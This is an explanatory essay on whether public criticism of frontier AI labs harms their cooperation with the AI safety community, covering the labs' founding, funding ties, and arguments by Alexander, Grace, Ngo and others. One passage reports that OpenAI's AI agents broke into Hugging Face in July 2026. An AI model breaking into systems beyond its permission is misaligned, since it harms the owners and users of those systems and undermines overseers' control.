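# Does public criticism of frontier AI labs erode cooperation with their safety staff?

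## How the safety community and the labs came to depend on each other

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab employs safety staff to make its models safe or to assess their dangers. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, charities and forum writers who work on the risk of advanced AI causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some of its members work at the labs.

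People worried about AI risk helped found all three labs, invested in them and went to work for them. The labs in turn have given safety researchers salaries, computing power and early access to new models. Some describe this as a truce, an informal understanding that the community doesn't attack the labs and the labs support safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 for keeping it, called it a sort of alliance. The community has disagreed for years about whether public criticism puts this cooperation at risk, and how much anyone would lose if it did.

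### How the labs began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, says that Legg had been an early participant in LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. It says he had also given talks on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*.

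The funder was the investor Peter Thiel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby put the sum at $2 million and said that nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune from Skype, also invested early and took a board seat. Yudkowsky had won him over to the subject in a four-hour conversation in 2009. Tallinn told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he wanted his investments to "displace money that doesn't care". Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

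OpenAI began a year later as an answer to Google, set up as a nonprofit by founders who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk testified in 2026, in his lawsuit against the company, that he had wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page seemed careless about AI safety, as Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. Musk owns a competing AI company and had reason to present the founding as public-spirited, so his testimony alone is weak evidence. But Altman's side, which disputes most of the rest of Musk's story, agrees with him about the aim. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that both men say they set out to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founding announcement from December 2015 is better evidence, because it predates their dispute. In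 it, OpenAI said that human-level AI could do as much damage, if built or used wrongly, as it could do good. Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, one of the most outspoken people warning about AI, as "critical in the decision" to start the company, Alton notes.

Anthropic repeated the pattern, this time in reaction to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a leading figure in OpenAI's work on large language models, left with colleagues to start the new company in 2021. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) announced that May. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested in that round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round of $580 million,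 when Anthropic had around 40 employees. He was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by reasoning how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes.

Tallinn funded the company despite misgivings. He told Semafor that it was good to have a safety-focused company, but that founding one was also "proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute who had moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

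### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's dealings with OpenAI show how close the ties could get. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to the lab over three years, a large sum for OpenAI at the time. By comparison, Musk says in his lawsuit that he gave $38 million, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026).

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on a partnership than on the money. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, where he expected to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems,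 and good basic research. The foundation also hoped for gains outside OpenAI, because it thought close involvement with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers open to people who wanted to do it.

The grant page ends with a disclosure of personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later, Daniela was president of Anthropic. Ties like these make it easy to raise concerns in private but awkward to publish them.

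Open Philanthropy had decided in advance to judge its partnership with OpenAI, including the board seat, by whether it had "resulted in concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". An anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, later pointed out how hard it is to show what a company would have done without a particular director. The comment is weak evidence about OpenAI's board, but the difficulty is real. Showing that quiet influence worked requires describing what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. Claims that public pressure worked have the same problem, because they require describing how a lab would have acted if nobody had criticised it.

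### What the cooperation consists of

"Cooperation" covers at least six kinds of exchange, and a lab could cut one while keeping the rest.

Hiring is probably the form of dependence that affects the most people. Labs recruit from the safety community, and safety researchers move between labs. Jan Leike, for example, started at DeepMind, went to OpenAI in 2021 and has since joined Anthropic. The labs have needed these recruits. Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, recalls that few colleagues took AGI seriously when Legg set up the team, and that it mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background.

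Access means what a lab lets outsiders see or use, such as unreleased models, internal records and staff time. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded after leaving the company, test early versions for dangerous capabilities. Safety staff get this sort of access as part of their jobs, while outsiders mostly need a lab's permission, which the lab can later withdraw.

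In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, at OpenAI, and Leike and Legg, at DeepMind, jointly wrote a paper with others on training an AI agent from human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and the agent learned from those choices. OpenAI later used the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT. Some people therefore see the work as a success for safety research, while others see it as help for the labs' product teams.

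At first, money flowed mostly from the community to the labs, as with Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. Some now flows the other way, through salaries and philanthropy. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has begun making grants, including a $40.5 million round for groups working on civic engagement and workforce development, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Those aren't AI safety groups, but any charity that hopes for such a grant has a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI harshly.

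The safety community and the labs advised each other in private. Karnofsky advised OpenAI during weekly visits, and Amodei and Christiano helped Open Philanthropy with technical judgements while they worked at OpenAI.

An informal channel lets someone with a concern warn a person with power over the lab without going to the press. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, used one. He testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman's conduct for the company's directors, Geo News reports. The board acted on his warning and removed Altman in November 2023, but Altman was back within days, after staff protested. Few people have a chief scientist's standing with a board, so this case is weak evidence of what happens when a junior researcher raises a concern.

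Most of these arrangements date from a time when the labs were small or short of money. In May 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing that could value it at $1 trillion, according to Geo News. Its foundation held a 26 percent stake, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy values at roughly $130 billion. The same month a jury rejected Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A $30 million grant would be unlikely to buy a board seat at OpenAI now. If the safety community still has something OpenAI wants, it is more likely to be skilled people and a good reputation than money.

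### A scale of public criticism

Public criticism here means any published disapproval of a lab. The term is so broad that two people can disagree about its effects simply because they have different kinds of criticism in mind, so it helps to sort it into five levels.

1. *A documented complaint about one act.* The critic names something a lab or its leader did and supplies evidence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury*. An article that reported this and stopped there would sit at level one.

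2. *A rating against a standard.* The critic sets out criteria, applies them to several labs and publishes the results. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, does this in its AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades.

3. *A charge that the leadership is untrustworthy.* The claim now concerns character, and it carries a prediction about future conduct. OpenAI's own board made such a charge in 2023 when it said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it.

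4. *Moral condemnation of working there.* The critic addresses employees and people who might become employees, and tells them that taking the job is wrong. Ngo comes close to this when he argues that a person with sound principles would be much less likely to join or stay at an unethical organisation in order to limit its harm from within.

5. *A call to halt the work.* An open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in 2023 asked the industry for a six-month pause. Anthropic didn't sign. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy, and Tallinn, who had led its first funding round, said he was disappointed.

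The higher the level, the more a lab would have to change to satisfy the critic. A lab can answer a level-one complaint by correcting a mistake, and it can raise a poor grade by publishing a missing document. A critic who calls the lab untrustworthy is asking for new leaders, and a critic at level five wants the lab to stop doing what it exists to do. Level four fits this order least well because the criticism falls on staff, including safety staff, who may have had no part in the decisions the critic objects to.

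A criticism's tone is separate from its level. The pause letter was courteous, while a complaint about a single contract clause can be furious. One piece can also mix levels. Harrison Dupré reports Murati's testimony about one false statement as part of a larger story about whether anyone can trust Altman, moving from level one to level three in a few paragraphs. A lab that reacts badly to such an article might be reacting to either part.

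### Three questions that people run together

To determine whether criticism reduces cooperation, researchers need to know which of the six exchanges shrank and how much criticism came before it. A lab might drop an outside tester but keep hiring from the same circle of people. It might also close a programme to save money in the same month that a critic publishes, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the criticism was the cause.

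Whether criticism changes a lab's conduct is a separate question from whether it erodes cooperation. A campaign's organisers could lose their access to the lab and still win what they asked for, or they could keep all their friendships there because nobody at the lab took any notice of the campaign.

The people who built this cooperation disagree about whether it was worth keeping. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed", and complained that labs whose leaders worried in private avoided acting on those worries in public. His judgement carries weight because he had known these companies for years as an investor, although in the same interview he called Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen. Ngo goes much further and holds that alignment researchers helped all three labs push towards AGI in the name of safety.

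If Ngo is right, a critic who damages the relationship may have done no harm. Alexander's case for restraint assumes the opposite, that the labs' safety teams and the labs' support for those teams are worth protecting. A person could therefore accept all the evidence that criticism drives the labs and the community apart and still want more criticism. Someone else could value the cooperation highly and still criticise freely, because they think the labs need safety researchers too much to punish them.

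## The case that criticism breaks a truce

In August 2022 Scott Alexander explained on his blog why people who feared AI weren't fighting the companies that built it, which was the question readers asked him most when he wrote about AI safety. He imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as part of one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety really did work that way. People who thought AI might end the world could instead have acted like real environmentalists, by showing some disapproval when a friend took a job making AI more powerful, or by pushing for laws strict enough to slow the industry down.

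He decided they shouldn't turn on the companies. A hostile campaign would mostly hurt the firms closest to the safety community, and the community would lose those firms' help.

Alexander calls this relationship a sort of alliance, never a truce, and Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which answers him, discusses it in terms of cooperation and defection. Two sides that make a truce have been fighting and expect to fight again if one of them breaks it, whereas allies want some of the same things. The labs have a reason to keep supporting safety work after a hostile article if they support it because they want safe models, but not if they support it in return for being left alone.

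Alexander also had in mind something more drastic than most criticism, either a campaign to shame the labs, like the ones climate activists run, or a safety community that "declared war" by trying as hard as it could to prevent AI research. That means condemning people for working at a lab or calling for the work to stop. His essay gives little reason to expect a lab to retaliate over a poor letter grade or a documented complaint about one broken promise.

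His case combines several claims, and evidence could check most of them.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaming slows the careful labs more than their rivals | Prediction | Staff departures and release dates at several labs after the same campaign |
| The world is worse off if a less careful lab builds advanced AI first | Partly a prediction, partly a guess about the far future | How differently the labs behave now, which settles only part of it |
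| Labs would cut safety teams, funding or model access | Prediction | Budgets, headcounts and testing agreements before and after criticism |
| AI researchers would come to dislike safety advocates | Prediction | Repeated surveys of researchers, and applications for safety jobs |
| Joint safety measures would collapse | Prediction | Which agreements ended, and the reasons the parties gave |
| Attacking the labs would be a betrayal | Moral judgement | No observation settles it, though it matters whether anyone made a promise |

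### Whether less careful rivals would gain

Shaming works only on people who can feel shame, and in 2022 Alexander thought that meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which listened to safety arguments and employed people who cared about them. If their leaders had a change of heart, or their employees complained and quit, he argued, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the first two dates, and that a delay of thirty years might give safety researchers time for a breakthrough. So the argument depends on how long a campaign would delay superintelligence and how much worse the next developer would be.

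Some people far more pessimistic than Alexander shared this worry. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She thinks even a year could be worth having, because safety researchers would get another year of work done and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020.

Grace also doubts that AI developers face the kind of race that would force them to hurry. She starts with a game in which two players can each build weapons at a cost of one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each should build regardless of what the other does. She then adds a chance that everything both players own is destroyed if either of them builds. If that chance is 50 percent, a player who builds alone expects to lose one unit, and if neither builds, neither loses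 anything. But if one player builds, the other expects to lose ten units by holding back and only six by building too. Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

That result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, copying the other player is the best policy only when that chance is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent a player should always build, and the median AI researcher in the survey that Grace cites put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. The game therefore supports her case less than it first seems to. She says, though, that its numbers are invented and that ten times the cost of building is the wrong value to assign to human extinction. Treating extinction as a greater loss would lower the 45 percent threshold.

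A second model by Grace bears more directly on Alexander's argument. It assumes a 7 percent chance of doom and a careful lab whose rival does no safety work. If the careful lab switches entirely to safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero. Grace finds that it should switch anyway, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, which was going to build regardless. The one-half is a guess, and the model also assumes that the careful lab moves its effort into safety. If its most worried employees quit instead, as Alexander feared, the lab might do less safety work than before.

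The kind of campaign matters too. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer 307th, sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they affect. Governments can slow every company in a country, including those that don't care about the risk. A voluntary agreement slows only the labs worried enough to join, and someone who refuses to work in AI out of concern removes one concerned person from the field. Alexander's point about shame applies to the voluntary agreement and the personal refusal, but has much less force against a critic who asks for a law binding every lab. Foreign companies could escape such a law, though, and Alexander considered China the biggest obstacle to regulation.

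The labs of 2026 only partly fit Alexander's picture. In July the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral got failing grades. The three labs Alexander wanted to spare still ranked above the rest, but below them Meta, Facebook's owner and one of the two rivals he feared, rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

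The institute also found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Its grades are a critic's judgement, since it chooses the criteria and also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Even so, they suggest that the leading labs are more careful than most of their competitors, which is a weaker claim than the truce argument needs. 307th expected companies to build the first AGI with "utmost caution", and a C falls far short of that. The world gains less from keeping the leading labs in front if they are less careful.

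### What the labs could take away

Alexander thought the labs' safety teams did good work and weren't there for show. The companies funded them well and gave them the latest models. He wrote that if the safety community declared war, "maybe" it would lose all of this. This was a forecast, and he gave no example of a lab that had retaliated.

The post by 307th describes similar losses with a different cause. It addresses people who avoid working in AI because they don't want to speed it up, and those who encourage them. One of its examples is Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, who had publicly asked people advancing AI capabilities to stop. If everyone who worried about the risk left the labs, 307th argues, the labs would hire fewer alignment researchers, at a time when more qualified people wanted such jobs than could get them. Alignment research would get worse, because researchers would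 have less access to computing power, know-how and the newest AI systems. The people who built those systems would be less likely to read their results.

Criticism could leave a lab with fewer employees who care about safety, even if the lab stays friendly and nobody there retaliates. A critic who tells people that working at a lab is wrong would cause these losses by persuading them.

How much harm losing a lab's support would do depends on what the labs contribute. A commenter under the post agreed that lab jobs were valuable while philanthropists funded too little alignment research, but doubted that the research needed cutting-edge models. 307th also complained in the comments about "terrible accusations" against the labs, and said many of the people who made them would admit when pressed that the labs might be reducing the risk. The commenter replied that plenty of people did not admit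 this and felt sure the world would be better off if the big labs, especially OpenAI, had never existed. Those people would see little harm in losing a lab's support. 307th thinks the labs do more good than harm, even if alignment turns out to depend on theoretical work that a small, poorly funded group could do just as well.

A lab's motives also affect what it would be willing to cut. Alexander believed the companies supported safety research because they liked it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it trained ChatGPT with a method that its own safety researchers had helped develop. A company that needs such work for its products has good reason to keep the people who do it, however harsh its outside critics become. It would lose much less by no longer letting an outside group test its models. If Alexander's forecast comes true, labs are therefore more likely to cut outsiders' access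 than to cut their safety teams. The best test of the forecast is how labs have treated critics who had such access.

### How AI researchers see safety advocates

In 2022 most people who might one day work on AI safety were students, academics or open-source programmers. Alexander thought they felt neutral or mildly positive about the subject, but that a war on AI research might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a group that wants to destroy their way of life. He expected safety advocates could still win over a few of them, but with more difficulty.

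Other people in the safety community made the same prediction. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thought a push for regulation to slow AI would fail and would leave AI researchers thinking of safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". In an Effective Altruism Forum thread started by the pseudonymous writer agrippa, a commenter argued that the safety community was much smaller than the group of people making AI more capable, so trying to ostracise that group might mainly put people off alignment research.

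307th argues that AI researchers' opinions matter because governments listen to them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement warning about AI risk, and 307th notes that it listed leading AI researchers first, not Yudkowsky. If everyone who took the risk seriously left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments that a pause was unnecessary. This argument supports having worried people inside AI research, but it counts against criticism only if criticism makes them leave or stops others from joining them.

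Richard Ngo gave a fuller version in 2023, while he worked at OpenAI and the forum was debating a pause in AI development. He sketched two futures. In the first, the safety community knows more than anyone about the newest AI systems, and young researchers join it because it's the best place to explore them. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to staff the agencies. In the second, the community becomes more like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most capable researchers, and activists oppose useful safety work, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting regulation is messy and full of gaps.

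Ngo had some evidence that this was beginning to happen. Someone in a safety setting had called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler", and he knew of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they thought it contributed to the problem. These are anecdotes, and Ngo said he had exaggerated both futures. He asked people campaigning for a pause to consider how their campaigns affected the community's culture, but he didn't ask them to stop.

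One reader pointed out that Ngo's job was a reason for caution. The reader had grown fonder of advertising after joining Google and more cynical about it after leaving, and asked Ngo to disclose his employer. Ngo did so within an hour. Another reader said the two futures would be just as persuasive with their outcomes swapped. A technical community could make progress too slowly to matter, or could speed up the race by sending talent to the labs, while a movement like environmentalism could win new laws and huge sums for research. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at raising money for renewable energy, but doubted that money would do as much for alignment, where progress is harder to measure. Most forum members who voted on his warning disagreed with it. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that he has since turned against his earlier fear of alienating OpenAI.

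Grace's best reply is that many AI researchers already think the technology is dangerous, so they may welcome a campaign for caution. About half the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. But a survey about extinction doesn't show how people respond when a stranger condemns their job. A researcher can put the risk at 10 percent and still resent being called immoral for working at OpenAI. To measure that response, surveys would need to ask the same researchers about safety advocates before and after a campaign, and distinguish those who had read an argument for slowing down from those who had been insulted.

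A later forum post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, extends the worry beyond recruitment. It argues that hostile talk about AI can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. The post concedes that it's hard to judge how much hostility a statement creates, or whether the benefits of open debate outweigh the harm, which makes the claim difficult to test. The argument also supports asking critics to be less hostile rather than silent, since they can often make the same complaint in a milder way.

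### Joint safety measures

In 2022 the labs and the safety community had a few shared projects that Alexander thought worth protecting. He knew of a team that wanted everyone to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening to it. Demis Hassabis sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down as it approached superintelligence, and perhaps other friendly labs would join him. Alexander would even have accepted rules that let only three big companies research AGI, if they had to do it slowly. He did not object to slowing down with the companies' agreement, but he opposed a campaign that treated them as enemies.

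Some joint measures have since gone ahead despite public attacks on the labs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed voluntary safety commitments and have at times tested each other's models before release. The 2023 calls for a pause did not end such work. This doesn't contradict Alexander, whose prediction was about an all-out campaign by the safety community. Tests between two labs also show little about how either treats outsiders.

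Fortune says that fierce competition between the labs and poor relations between their leaders endanger this cooperation. If rivalry is the main threat, less outside criticism won't save joint safety measures.

By 2026 Alexander thought the time for a slowdown had come. That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander (2026) argued that people should start coordinating a slowdown immediately, because it would take a long time to arrange. A day later he added that his post was already out of date, since more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter on the subject.

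The letter is some evidence against the view that years of criticism have stopped lab employees from listening to safety arguments. It's weaker evidence that criticism helped. A serious accident had just happened, and it may have persuaded people whom no critic could. More employees might also have signed if earlier critics had been gentler. But the letter fits Alexander's old hope that lab employees would help slow AI development.

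### Whether anyone agreed to a truce

A truce normally has terms and someone on each side who can enforce them, but the labs and the safety community had neither. Nobody could have promised anything on behalf of a loose network of researchers, donors and forum writers, many of whom disagreed with each other. Grace complains that people say "we" without asking who belongs to the group. They worry that "we" will damage "our" relationship with the labs, she writes, as if everyone concerned about AI had to follow one strategy.

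Still, people can hold back together without agreeing to. One of Grace's own examples is Victorian clothing, which many people find more beautiful than modern clothing but almost nobody wears in the street because it would look odd. Reluctance to criticise the labs could have lasted for similar reasons, as people noticed that their friends and colleagues kept quiet. A custom like that can have real effects, and a lab may come to rely on it, but a person who stops following it hasn't broken a promise.

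For this reason the charge of betrayal is the weakest part of the case. Grace accepts that labs might react badly to a push for slower progress, but she says people should call that danger "we might get punished", because words like "defection" imply that the critics have acted dishonourably. She asks why cooperation should mean that safety advocates keep quiet while the labs keep building something dangerous. If it's only because the labs have more power, the advocates may be wise to stay quiet, but they have no obligation to. Grace also thinks talk of betrayal could help cause the hostility it warns about, because lab employees who keep hearing that a call for caution is an attack on them may start to see it as one.

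Her other reply is that plenty of people outside the safety community have a stake in AI and could campaign without betraying anybody. Alexander had already listed some possible partners, including trade unions and opponents of government surveillance. These groups don't risk losing safety jobs or early access to models. Relying on them reduces the risk of retaliation reasonably well, unless a lab finds out that safety donors are paying for the campaign and blames them. Alexander's worry about less careful rivals remains, because a union's campaign would also have the most effect on the companies that can be shamed.

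A lab is also limited in how it can retaliate because it doesn't face a single opposing party. It can't easily punish the whole safety community for one person's article without upsetting its own safety staff and people it hopes to hire. It can much more easily stop working with the critic or the organisation that published the article. If labs do punish criticism, the harm may fall heavily on a few people and barely affect most of the community.

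## The case that criticism is needed for accountability

Richard Ngo once shared Alexander's fear of turning the labs against the safety community. In August 2020, Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work might raise the risk of an AI catastrophe even if everyone there meant well. Ngo gave the post a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. He rediscovered the vote while writing *What just happened?* (published in August 2026). He thinks he cast it because he was scared the community would alienate OpenAI, and he is horrified at how sycophantic he was.

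Ngo now believes fear like his did serious damage, because it kept people from holding the labs accountable. A lab is accountable if it has to explain its conduct and faces some consequence for breaking its commitments. Ngo wants individuals to insist on honest public conversations about what went wrong, and then to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based partly on who is willing to have those conversations. He doesn't want a tribunal, since he trusts no existing institution to run one.

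### How silence may have helped the labs

Safety researchers who joined the labs often defended the choice by arguing that their research would advance safety more than AI capabilities, or would use up the easy progress now so that later progress came more slowly. Such arguments depend on guesses about what would otherwise have happened, so a clever person can usually find one that favours a job they already want. Colleagues can correct for this by pointing it out. According to Ngo, people in the safety community seldom did, because they feared criticising powerful people and habitually assumed that others had honest motives. People who privately doubted a leader's reasoning couldn't tell who else did, and Altman and Amodei got the benefit of the doubt for years.

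One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, a co-founder of the lab, presenting it as safety work, arguing roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about safety. The project led directly to ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI. Open criticism of the safety argument might have kept some of those researchers away, though Ngo doesn't show that OpenAI would have struggled to replace them.

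Ngo also recalls Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in software would make AGI safer. If powerful chips accumulate while software lags, a breakthrough could suddenly run on all of them, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to react. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of chips. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, though Altman may have changed his mind. Either way, if colleagues had challenged the original argument in public, Altman would have found it harder to drop without explanation.

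Paul Christiano's case shows how keeping disagreement private can mislead outsiders. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed OpenAI's push for larger language models while working there. But Ngo could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from that period, only praise for its safety team. People who respected Christiano took his presence as a point in favour of OpenAI's strategy. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, though Christiano has since told Ngo that he didn't support the scaling in question. Ngo admits that he and most of his safety colleagues at OpenAI were no more outspoken than Christiano.

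Ngo's testimony is good evidence of why one person opposed criticism, even though he is reconstructing his motive years later, but it is weak evidence of what harm the silence did. His vote didn't bury Shimi's post, which ended with a score of 53, and nobody knows whether a fiercer debate in 2020 would have changed OpenAI's plans. Ngo doesn't claim to be sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is sure that great power shouldn't go to people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they promise, or to a community that fails to hold them accountable.

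### The early critics of OpenAI

Scott Alexander was among those who publicly criticised OpenAI in its first month. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he objected to the lab's founding idea of giving everyone access to its technology. He thought this made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because no single owner could then gain too much power, but that if AI improved suddenly, open access would favour whoever was most careless. His later case for restraint was therefore not a case against all criticism.

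Ben Hoffman wrote *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) just after Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which he said was larger than the funder's recent grants to four other AI safety organisations combined. DeepMind had previously held a comfortable lead and had time to stop and check its work. Hoffman argued that a strong competitor would make it hurry, and that OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help less careful groups catch up. He said he had discussed this with many people in the AI risk community and hadn't found one who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

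If Hoffman's acquaintances were typical, the community's largest funder was backing a lab that many people privately thought was a mistake. One reader thanked him for saying what a lot of people were probably thinking.

Hoffman was less successful at forecasting. He thought it more likely that neither lab's research would matter much for superintelligence, and that OpenAI would do most of its harm by drawing money and talent away from real safety work. He considered the race a less likely danger, but it is much closer to what happened.

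One commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* knew a machine-learning researcher who worried less about superintelligence than about being murdered by rationalists, as members of the LessWrong community often call themselves. Hoffman begged readers not to consider violence and said the right thing was to state their concerns openly, as he was doing. Another commenter then brought up the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that someone about to damage something everyone shares, when nobody else has done so, has probably misjudged the harms or the benefits.

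That warning came up in a discussion of violence, but the same reasoning could discourage critics. Suppose ten people could each publish an attack that would damage a relationship they all depend on. Nine decide it would do more harm than good, but the tenth publishes and all ten live with the result. Someone about to speak first should therefore treat the other nine's silence as a sign that speaking is a mistake. But it is only a sign of this if the nine kept quiet because they had weighed the costs and benefits. If they were worried about their jobs or friendships, their silence is weak evidence about whether the criticism is right.

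Some people also keep quiet because of a contract. Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, later wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a partial defence of the lab. A commenter on the post was troubled that people had signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, promising not to criticise it. The people who knew most might be unable to speak, so their silence was weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

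Shimi's 2020 question got polite, mixed answers. One person expected OpenAI to do more harm than good by hurrying towards AGI, but praised its caution in releasing models and its cap on investors' profits. Another, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, said it would be very easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were lowering the risk and very difficult to name three who were raising it. They also encouraged people who took safety seriously to consider working there. These replies suggest that the community could discuss OpenAI in general terms but was reluctant to criticise individuals, which is a milder problem than the one Ngo describes.

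### What public criticism can do

Private advice can influence a lab, but outsiders don't learn what the advice was or whether anyone took it. In 2023 Altman showed a safety researcher a draft of an OpenAI post about its plans for AGI. The researcher sent comments, and Altman cut or reworded some passages. The researcher, who felt that Altman hadn't engaged with the main arguments, published the comments, so anyone could compare them with the final post.

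Publishing criticism helps people deciding how to deal with a lab. Someone considering a job there hears mostly from its own employees. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems, warned in the comments on *What just happened?* that staff at AI companies may pick out favourable evidence or exaggerate the good a recruit could do. He advised people to discuss the decision with someone thoughtful who doesn't work at an AI company. That person can only help if they can find out what the lab has done.

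Lawmakers need outside information too. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then asked about its effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but still didn't mention extinction. Marcus exposed the evasion but couldn't make Altman answer fully.

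Criticism can also create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. For example, five donors might each suspect that a lab has broken a promise. If each believes the other four still trust the lab, each will expect to be the only one withdrawing support. If all five read an article about the broken promise and see the others discuss it, each can withdraw expecting others to do the same.

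Criticism can hold a lab to its promises only if people agree on what it promised. Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Several employees later told a forum member that this had never been an explicit commitment. Ngo argues that if Amodei had stated the intention publicly, the community and Anthropic's own staff could have responded properly when he abandoned it. As far as Ngo knows, no employee has publicly resigned over the change.

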